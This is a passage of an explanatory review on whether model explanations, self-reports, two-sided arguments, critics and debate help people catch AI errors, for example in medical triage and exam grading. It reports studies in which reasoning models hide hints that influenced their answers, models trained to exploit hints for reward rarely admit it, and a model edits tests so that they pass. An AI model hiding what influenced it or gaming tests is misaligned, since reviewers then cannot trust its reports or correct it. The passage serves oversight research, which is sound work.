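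People may also benefit less from explanations than models do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time. Language models doing the same task gained about 15 to 30 percentage points in accuracy, so the gains in the larger study, where all the predictors were models, may not apply to human reviewers.

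One participant in Hong and Roth's study read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Explanations like this can lead a reader to change a correct prediction to a wrong one by including a persuasive detail that doesn't affect the model's next answer.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. To test whether it truthfully reports what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a truthful chain of thought would mention the professor.

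The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. After further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

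Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, using 498 exam questions, and collected 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly double its earlier figure. These results aren't clear evidence of progress since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit and his criterion for acknowledging them was looser. Scoring the same responses with a different method also raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%.

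How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, 54% of those that cited a professor, and 36% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. A doctor's AI system is more likely to encounter the last two kinds, as a colleague's opinion or its own earlier note on the chart.

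The models omitted the hint more often in their final answers, which are often all that reviewers see. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned it in about 88% of their private reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

Planted hints are artificial, and they become less useful for testing as models learn to ignore them. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

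### Training models to report on themselves

Special training might teach models to describe themselves accurately if ordinary training doesn't. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to altered questions. The training penalized a model for misreporting whether a hint had affected its answer, but not for following the hint.

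In one example, a user had eaten her husband's last donut and suggested that this wasn't morally unacceptable. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed without mentioning her opinion. After training, its reasoning stated that most people would judge the act unacceptable and that it was adjusting its answer to match her view. On a set of logic questions, the second model could detect 87% of influential hints from the reasoning, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%.

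The improvement was narrow. Prediction accuracy rose by only about two points when the altered questions were ordinary variations rather than questions with a hint removed. Training also did little for hints against an answer, such as a comment that one option is incorrect. This gap is worrying because reviewers need to know what evidence against an answer the model took into account.

More varied training may help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find its causes. For example, they found that Google's Gemma 3 27B made mistakes about a short function. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a random whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a"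 and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer yes or no to questions such as "If the parameters had other names, would your description change?" The models improved substantially on new behaviours, on conversations from a different source and on the standard hint test. The researchers point out that, for a single question, making the edit and running the model again is simpler. Training would be more valuable if it taught models to volunteer causes that nobody had thought to test, but the researchers' attempts to teach this had mixed results.

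Reading the model's internal activity instead of asking it didn't help either. A strong model given three tools for doing this predicted the effect of an edit no better than when it saw only the conversation.

Two other studies suggest that models trained to report on themselves can draw on self-knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often couldn't explain their internal processes without training, but that after training they explained them more accurately than other models trained on the same task. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model learned from explanations that stayed fixed while its behaviour changed, yet its own explanations matched its current behaviour better than the fixed ones did.

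A more direct approach is to have the model report its own misconduct. In December 2025, OpenAI described training models to write a "confession" after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the reward for an honest confession was separate from the reward for the task. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program but instead edits the tests so that they pass. If admitting this lowered its task score, training would teach it not to confess. With separate rewards, confessing doesn't affect that score.

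The method had a low false-negative rate, so models that misbehaved usually admitted it. Honest mistakes are harder for a reviewer, though. Gemma broke no rule when it misread the function, and a model can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed. A related method, self-report fine-tuning, does train models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. According to *Split Personality Training*, this also made them more likely to admit to hidden objectives researchers had given them.

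### Conditions that don't require self-knowledge

A model that describes itself inaccurately can still give a reviewer a useful falsifying condition. If Gemma's answer is that the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, a single 10 or 11 would prove the answer wrong. This condition follows from the answer itself, so Gemma could state it without identifying the parameter names as the source of its error. A programmer could check by calling the function 20 times. Each call has a one-in-five chance of returning 10 or 11, so all 20 would miss the error only about 1% of the time.

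The troponin condition is harder to get right because it depends on medical knowledge, and the same gap in that knowledge can make both the answer and the condition wrong. A model that mistakenly believed one normal troponin test on arrival was conclusive might answer "muscular" and say that this test could have proved it wrong. A model could also choose a condition that is unlikely ever to be met. The doctor can at least look up what troponin shows and when to measure it, but she has no such reference for what the model relied on.

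Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, offer some support for putting facts about the question ahead of facts about the model. They measured how well explanations help a reader judge whether an answer is right, rather than predict what the model will say next. Among the seven models they compared, the more accurate ones tended to do worse on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact-check or a comparison with other attempts at the same math problem, helped readers more than rewording explanations or stating confidence more carefully, which made no improvement. Most of the readers were language models, although their judgments agreed moderately well with those of 19 students.

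However, some reasons to doubt an answer concern only the model, and no test on the patient will reveal them. Suppose a triage nurse wrote "probably muscular" on the chart and the system repeated it. The answer might still be right, but it would add nothing to the nurse's opinion, and a doctor who took it as a second opinion would be too confident for the three hours until the next troponin result. A faithful explanation would have shown her that the system was repeating the note. Without one, she would find out only if she suspected the note, deleted it and ran the system again.

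## Do reviewers catch more errors when shown reasons for and against?

A model can write a two-sided explanation without knowing how it reached its answer, because the reasons are about the question rather than the model. In several experiments, people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a justification. They usually accepted fewer right answers too, so it is less clear that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One large experiment with radiologists suggests the opposite.

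### Arguments for and against a claim

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims about subjects covered in Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool people. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw a justification by ChatGPT that included its verdict, a fourth saw both the passages and the justification, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

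| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's justification | 74% | 87% | 35% |

There were only two possible verdicts, so being right 35% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong meant accepting 65% of its errors. The figures imply a d′ (the measure of discrimination introduced earlier) of about 0.74 with the justification and 0.91 with the passages, but with so few people that difference could be chance. People were faster with the justification, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

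Showing people both arguments significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the justification. But it didn't make them more accurate overall than showing them the passages did, and Si and colleagues still recommend reading the passages.

One pair of arguments shows how seeing both sides can help. They concerned a true claim, that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against the claim used proposals for future missions as proof that several spacecraft had been there, and treated 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13". A reader can see that this argument fails without knowing any astronomy. But seeing both sides helps in this way only if the model's arguments for falsehoods are bad, and newer models can produce good ones, as GPT-5 did in Jones's experiments.

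The comparison also changed two things at once, because the people who saw the justification also saw ChatGPT's verdict, while those who saw both arguments did not. The people who saw both arguments may have accepted fewer errors only because they weren't shown a verdict.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that AI tools withhold their verdict. He describes two friends, both with good judgment. Bluster tells people what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what they are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that most AI tools behave like Bluster. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

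Miller's proposed tool would present evidence for and against whichever options the person wanted to consider, and wouldn't necessarily recommend one. Miller counts explaining why a recommended answer beats its rivals as Bluster, because all of the evidence then favours the recommendation. He intends his approach for decisions with fairly high stakes and enough time to explore the options.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A simple statistical model also made a prediction for each house. The researchers had picked the houses so that it was wrong about half of them. The evidence consisted of a score for each feature *x*, such as the age of the house, under each hypothesis *h*:

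score = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive score supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the features are independent, the scores add up. With the ratios from the chest-pain example, tenderness scores log 0.39, or −0.94, for the hypothesis "heart attack", and sweating scores log 3.6, or +1.28. The total of +0.34 corresponds to the modest rise in the odds calculated there.

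One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price range it referred to. The third saw the evidence about all three price ranges but no prediction.

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.28 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 59% | 54% | 0.12 |
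| Evidence for and against every price range | 76% | 53% | 0.61 |

This helps separate the two changes in the fact-checking experiment. Hiding the prediction accounted for nearly all of the fall in agreement with wrong predictions, but it also made people agree much less with right ones. Adding the evidence about the other price ranges restored most of the agreement with right predictions and none of the agreement with wrong ones. I would hope for this result from a two-sided explanation, and I know of no clearer demonstration among these experiments.

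The d′ figures need some caution because people who can't see a prediction can match it only by reaching the same conclusion. Participants also chose among three price ranges, so someone who avoided the model's wrong answer could still pick the other wrong one. Le and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which takes confidence into account and is better when lower. It improved only modestly, from 0.290 with the recommendation to 0.267 with the full evidence. The model's high error rate also made wariness more useful. With a model that was right 80% of the time, the lost agreement with right predictions would lower accuracy by about five points, while the reduced agreement with wrong ones would raise it by four at most.

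Showing reasons for and against can't help when the evidence is misleading. For one house, the right answer was "high", but all of the evidence favoured "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose "medium".

A hospital study found that clinicians like this kind of arrangement. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months following a Norwegian team whose system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The clinicians came to trust the system once a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they didn't need to know how it worked internally. But the test covered nine infants, the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, and their trust doesn't show that they would catch the system's errors.

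### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

The most direct comparison of justifications with two-sided explanations is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026). The participants were high-school graduates, who judged answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

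Each of the five conditions had about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), a summary of the trace, a justification that a second model wrote afterward, or that second model's reasons for and against the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
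|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People who read the trace told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who read both sides, and even the justification raised d′, a measure of this ability, well above its level with the bare answer. They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer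 did, but the summary also did both.

The two-sided explanation differed from the trace mainly in how it affected people's readiness to accept answers. The trace and the justification made people readier to accept any answer, while people who read both sides were no readier than those who saw only the answer. Whether the trace or the two-sided explanation is better depends on how often the AI is right. When half the answers were wrong, accuracy was about 60% with either. At the same acceptance rates, if the AI were right 80% of the time, accuracy would be 69% with the trace and 65% with the two-sided explanation. If it were right 30% of the time, accuracy would be 55% with the trace and 57% with the two-sided explanation.

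Any of these differences could be due to chance. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% (52 of 96 decisions) to 46.9% (45 of 96), with a rough 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of seven. The gain in d′ over the bare answer was 0.38, with an interval of about −0.13 to 0.89. Both intervals should be wider, because each person made several of the decisions and half of the decisions about wrong answers concerned the same two problems. The results are consistent with showing both sides having a large benefit or no benefit.

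The participants' ratings suggest why the trace might have informed them. They found the justification helpful 83% of the time but the trace only 56.5% of the time. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published rates imply that R1 was wrong in about 56% of the cases with unhelpful traces and 45% of those with helpful ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign of error, though participants reacted as if it were a strong one. A second model asked to justify the answer would tend to remove that sign.

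The reasons against an answer were often generic. In the paper's example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the reasons against its answer included that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or make a mistake in integrating by parts. These concerns apply to any solution of the problem, so they give no reason to think that this one contains the mistake. A more specific objection was that the answer would be option B if a certain smaller integral came out as −1 instead of 1. A reader who could do the calculation would get 1 and rule out that error. This objection is close to a falsifying condition, but few participants could have used it.

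Objections may even have misled people who knew the material. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80% with the bare answer and 61.5% with both sides. Among those who thought they could solve the problem given more time, it was 47% with the bare answer and 64% with both sides. These subgroups are even smaller, so the contrast is only weak evidence, but it would fit Palta's finding that objections made obviously right answers seem less plausible.

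### Objections for people who trust the AI too much

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) expected counter-explanations to help most when someone trusted the AI too much, so they tried showing them only then.

Lay people answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated, with errors assigned at random. One version was right 71% of the time and an overconfident version 64% of the time.

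Trust made a large difference. Doctors who initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

In one condition, people saw a counter-explanation whenever their trust was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance was 10–23% lower and accuracy 8–20% higher than among people who never saw one. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance was 19–36% lower, so in at least one setting people must also have rejected fewer of the AI's right answers. The benefits were weaker when counter-explanations appeared on every problem. With the overconfident AI, highly trusting people who saw them on every problem did worse than those who saw none.

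The importance of timing suggests that the objections worked largely by changing how readily people accepted the AI's answers. On the science questions, people alone were right 67% of the time and the better AI 71% of the time. Since the AI's errors were random, it must have been right in only about 55% of the cases where they disagreed. With odds that close to even, strongly favoring either the AI's answers or one's own reduces accuracy. An objection that made an over-trusting person warier would therefore help her even if it contained no useful information about the question, but it could hurt someone who was already wary. Justifications had the opposite effect, reducing under-reliance by 13–31% when shown only when trust was low.

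Some of the benefit may also have come from slowing people down. In a separate test, highly trusting people became more accurate when they just had to wait ten seconds before deciding. The justifications came with a 15-second wait, and the counter-explanations probably did too.

The poor results when objections always appeared may have another cause. People who still rate their trust at nine or ten after reading an objection to every answer are probably unusual. Comparing them with highly trusting people who saw no objections therefore involves different kinds of people, even though the researchers assigned the conditions at random.

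The objections were mild. The researchers had told GPT-4o to say that it believed the answer was right, then give one or two reasons why it might not be. It could do this for any answer. A follow-up with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, used a more informative method. The model attempted each question ten times and gave the majority answer. When a highly trusting person was about to see that answer, the system showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. An objection therefore appeared only when the ten attempts had not all agreed. Over-reliance at high trust was 42% with these objections and 56% without them, with 30 people in each group.

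This approach would be hard to use in practice. The AI has to know how much the person trusts it, and the researchers' attempts to infer this from behaviour did poorly. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which reviewers rarely do. The evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of decisions, because fewer than ten people in most conditions had enough high-trust or low-trust decisions to analyse individually.

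The results are still a reason for caution about proposals to always show objections. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as devil's advocates toward AI explanations, pointing out rival interpretations, possible biases and small changes that would flip the output. It offers seven sets of instructions for this and says they still need testing. If objections appear every time, people may stop reading them closely, as Srinivasan and Thomason suspect their participants did.

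### A list of alternatives that misled radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that showing people alternatives makes them more careful. In late 2025, 101 American radiologists, with almost 14 years' experience on average, diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with a step-by-step justification, or a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a comment on each.

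In the table, the ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. For the list, "diagnosis" means the first of the five.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over working alone | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step justification | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |
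| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists with the step-by-step justification were 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list (confidence interval 3.2 to 16.3). They followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses less than half as often. Doctors routinely draw up such lists, called differential diagnoses, to avoid settling on an answer too soon, but here the list seems to have had the opposite effect.

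However, the objections were really to the alternatives, not to the first diagnosis. One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma first, calling it the best fit, followed by four other conditions that it described as less likely and gave reasons to dismiss. Melanoma wasn't on the list. The list therefore served as a justification for its first entry, which is what Miller meant by Bluster. A two-sided explanation would have had to include a finding that metastatic carcinoma explained badly.

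Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in four of the 20 cases. In three others it came second, and doctors would have had to overrule GPT-4's ranking to choose it.

GPT-4's accuracy explains part of the gap. Its first diagnosis was right in 13 cases with the list and 16 with step-by-step reasoning. The three extra errors, 15% of the cases, could in principle produce the whole 9.7-point difference in the radiologists' accuracy. The step-by-step justification still came out ahead after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But its advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's answer was equally right or equally wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 96% with the list, 94% with the justification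 and 90% with the bare diagnosis. These percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, and GPT-4 was presumably right about nearly all of them, given such high scores. This suggests that the list did no harm when GPT-4 was right, but it provides little evidence about its effect when GPT-4 was wrong.

The difference in how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses is harder to attribute to which cases GPT-4 got wrong. Suppose the four cases it got wrong with step-by-step explanations were among the seven it got wrong with the list, and radiologists followed those four at the same 30% rate. Even if every radiologist had followed the other three errors, the overall rate would have been 60%, which is below the lowest figure for the list. The list itself therefore probably increased over-reliance.

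Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step justification as with almost no explanation, so the paper gives the justification too much credit when it says that explaining the reasoning helped them find errors. They did better with the justification than with the bare diagnosis because they followed right diagnoses slightly more often and because GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right.

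Specialists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses accepted most of the AI's errors. This matters because many designers would regard such a list as a balanced explanation. The result doesn't show that alternatives backfire in general, and the experiment didn't test whether real objections to the first diagnosis would have helped the specialists catch more of the errors.

### Making people warier without making them wrong

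Over-reliance is fairly easy to reduce if you accept more under-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4o's advice to 400 people. One added a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the answer, one highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence, and one gave guidance but left people to work out the answer. Everyone attempted two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw the advice and answered again.

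The changes reduced over-reliance, but they generally also made people follow good advice less. Only the disclaimer, a fixed warning simpler than the other two designs, improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. There were two of those questions, so the result may not generalise. On both tasks, leaving out the answer helped people stick to their own judgment when they should, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

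Another approach, "cognitive forcing", makes people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, for example by asking them to decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Miller reports that overall performance didn't improve significantly. People also liked the most effective designs least. Miller's audience may have preferred Prudence in theory, but people using a system every day might not. People who enjoy thinking hard, the group that best resisted persuasion in Jones's experiments, also benefited more than others.

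In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted which answer a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. Compared with ordinary justifications, these explanations improved the 628 participants' ability to decide without the AI and didn't reduce their accuracy while they were using it. Better skills could help reviewers catch errors over time.

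On any single case, though, this still justifies the system's answer, and it targets the reviewer's own doubts. If the doctor suspected a heart attack because her patient was sweating, the system would explain why sweating needn't mean that. She learns something if "muscular" is the right answer, but if he is having a heart attack, the explanation leads her to drop the correct diagnosis.

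## Do critics and debates help a reviewer who knows less than the model?

A model asked for reasons against an answer can list mistakes that anyone might make, like many of the generic objections in the last section. A separate AI system whose only job is to show that the answer is wrong might do better, because developers can reward it for finding real errors and it may notice something that the first system missed or left out.

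This would help most when the reviewer knows less than the AI. She may be unable to find a flaw herself but able to recognize it once someone points it out.

### Consultancy, debate and critique

In *consultancy*, researchers assign a model an answer, which may be right or wrong. The model argues for that answer, and the reviewer questions the model. Suppose the doctor can't see the chart and the consultant's assigned answer is "muscular". The consultant tells her that the man's chest hurts when pressed. When she asks about the ECG and the troponin, it replies truthfully that both were normal. She learns about his sweating only if she thinks to ask.

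In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and the reviewer picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising someone on a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the person's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali would still have beaten her original answer. The person therefore follows a single chain of objections instead of weighing everything that could be said about three destinations.

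In *critique*, a model lists faults in an output without having to defend an alternative. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with the folder's path. The critic pointed out that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. For example, a file in "/safedir-old" would pass, which a programmer could confirm in a few seconds.

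### Why lying should be harder than refuting

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million, which the reviewer can't count. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures must be false, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the reviewer only has to check whether it is prime.

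Alice has to keep her lie consistent at every step, while Bob only has to follow it. But this works because Bob can always tell which half is wrong and the reviewer can check the last step. Irving and colleagues present the example as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for people judging ordinary arguments.

### Debates about stories the reviewer hadn't read

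*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive results with human reviewers. People, most of them from New York University's debate team, stood in for future AI systems and argued about science-fiction stories that the reviewer hadn't read. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters, and tried both people and AI models as reviewers. The table shows how often reviewers chose the right one of two answers.

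| Who argued | Who reviewed | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI models | 54% | 76% |

Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a reviewer who always believed them would have scored 50%. Accuracy is therefore a better measure of how well reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones here than in most of the experiments described so far.

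Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived reviewers 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes in these consultancies, the reviewer had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had every reason to quote that evidence. GPT-4 was worse at deceiving reviewers than the human consultants were. Michael and colleagues found that reviewers did better when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%), which probably explains why debate added nothing in the second row.

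Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the most convincing one. AI reviewers then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is the most encouraging result from the period, because models have become more persuasive since then.

However, an opponent can help in these experiments just by quoting the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, some with a text hidden from the reviewer and some with nothing hidden. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the reviewers were mostly weaker models. Debate beat consultancy in every type of task. But on questions about maths, science and logic, where the reviewer had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the reviewer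 answer alone. On the tasks with a hidden text, reviewers did best when they could read it themselves.

Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from supplying missing text. The doctor usually has the chart but may lack the knowledge to interpret it, so her situation is closer to the tasks where debate helped little.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an AI arguing for the answer it preferred. Reviewers found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong when it had no opponent. Adding an opponent led them to accept far fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Because the AI answered about 84% of the maths, science and logic questions correctly, rejecting more right answers cancelled out the benefit of rejecting more wrong ones for the best reviewer, and outweighed it for weaker reviewers.

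### Critics that find faults and invent them

Critique has a similar drawback, because a critic can describe a fault that isn't there. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for faults in short summaries, with or without eight suggestions from a model. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft.

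Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The share of objections that were valid hardly changed (71% and 73%), but people made more objections with help. The published figures imply that invalid objections rose from about 0.2 per summary to 0.4.

McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a stronger critic called CriticGPT by paying programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rate critiques of that code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did. People using CriticGPT made these errors less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people without it.

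The critic caught more real bugs when it made more claims, but it also invented more. Like the reviewer, it can be too ready to object. A critic that objects to everything will catch every error, but its objections won't help the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones.

CriticGPT also flagged problems in ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When second reviewers saw these answers with the critiques, they substantially lowered the ratings of 24% of them. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that gap must come from real errors that the critic found, but some could come from people believing mistaken critiques. Neither study had people accept or reject answers known to be right, so neither shows how much under-reliance the critics caused.

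### Newer trials with human reviewers

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics. Each person judged a claim, discussed it with either one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate), and judged it again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy.

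Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearest among people with mainstream views. The two methods corrected about the same share of their wrong first judgments (43% for debate and 42% for consultancy), but consultancy overturned 36% of their right ones, compared with 13% for debate. The second debater seems to have helped mainly by defending what people already had right. Among skeptics, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

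In both designs the AI argues for falsehoods because it was told to, whereas a reviewer normally faces an AI that is trying to be right and usually succeeds. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, July 2025) studied that situation. The researchers told 192 people that an AI was correct most of the time, then gave each of them four hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the AI, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

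People who read both arguments were 73% accurate and the others 69%, which wasn't a significant difference. Both groups would have scored 75% by copying the AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. In most of the 72 cases where someone overcame a wrong answer, they had caught the AI contradicting itself or had worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the AI had argued for the right answer this time. The AI was GPT-3.5, and catching contradictions should be harder with a more consistent model.

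In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time, about 20 minutes per question, to research GPT-4's answers to 48 questions online. For half of them, GPT-4 also listed things to check. For a Lojban translation, it suggested looking up whether "klaku" means "cry". The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Since both groups were checking the answers, the experiment shows only that GPT-4's suggestions were no better than people's own ideas about what to look up.

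Recchia and colleagues also reexamined *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which found that people chatting with an unreliable model outperformed both the model and people working alone. But on factual questions, those who chatted for longer did worse. People may have done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy requires no skill at judging the model's arguments and would stop working once the model knew everything they did.

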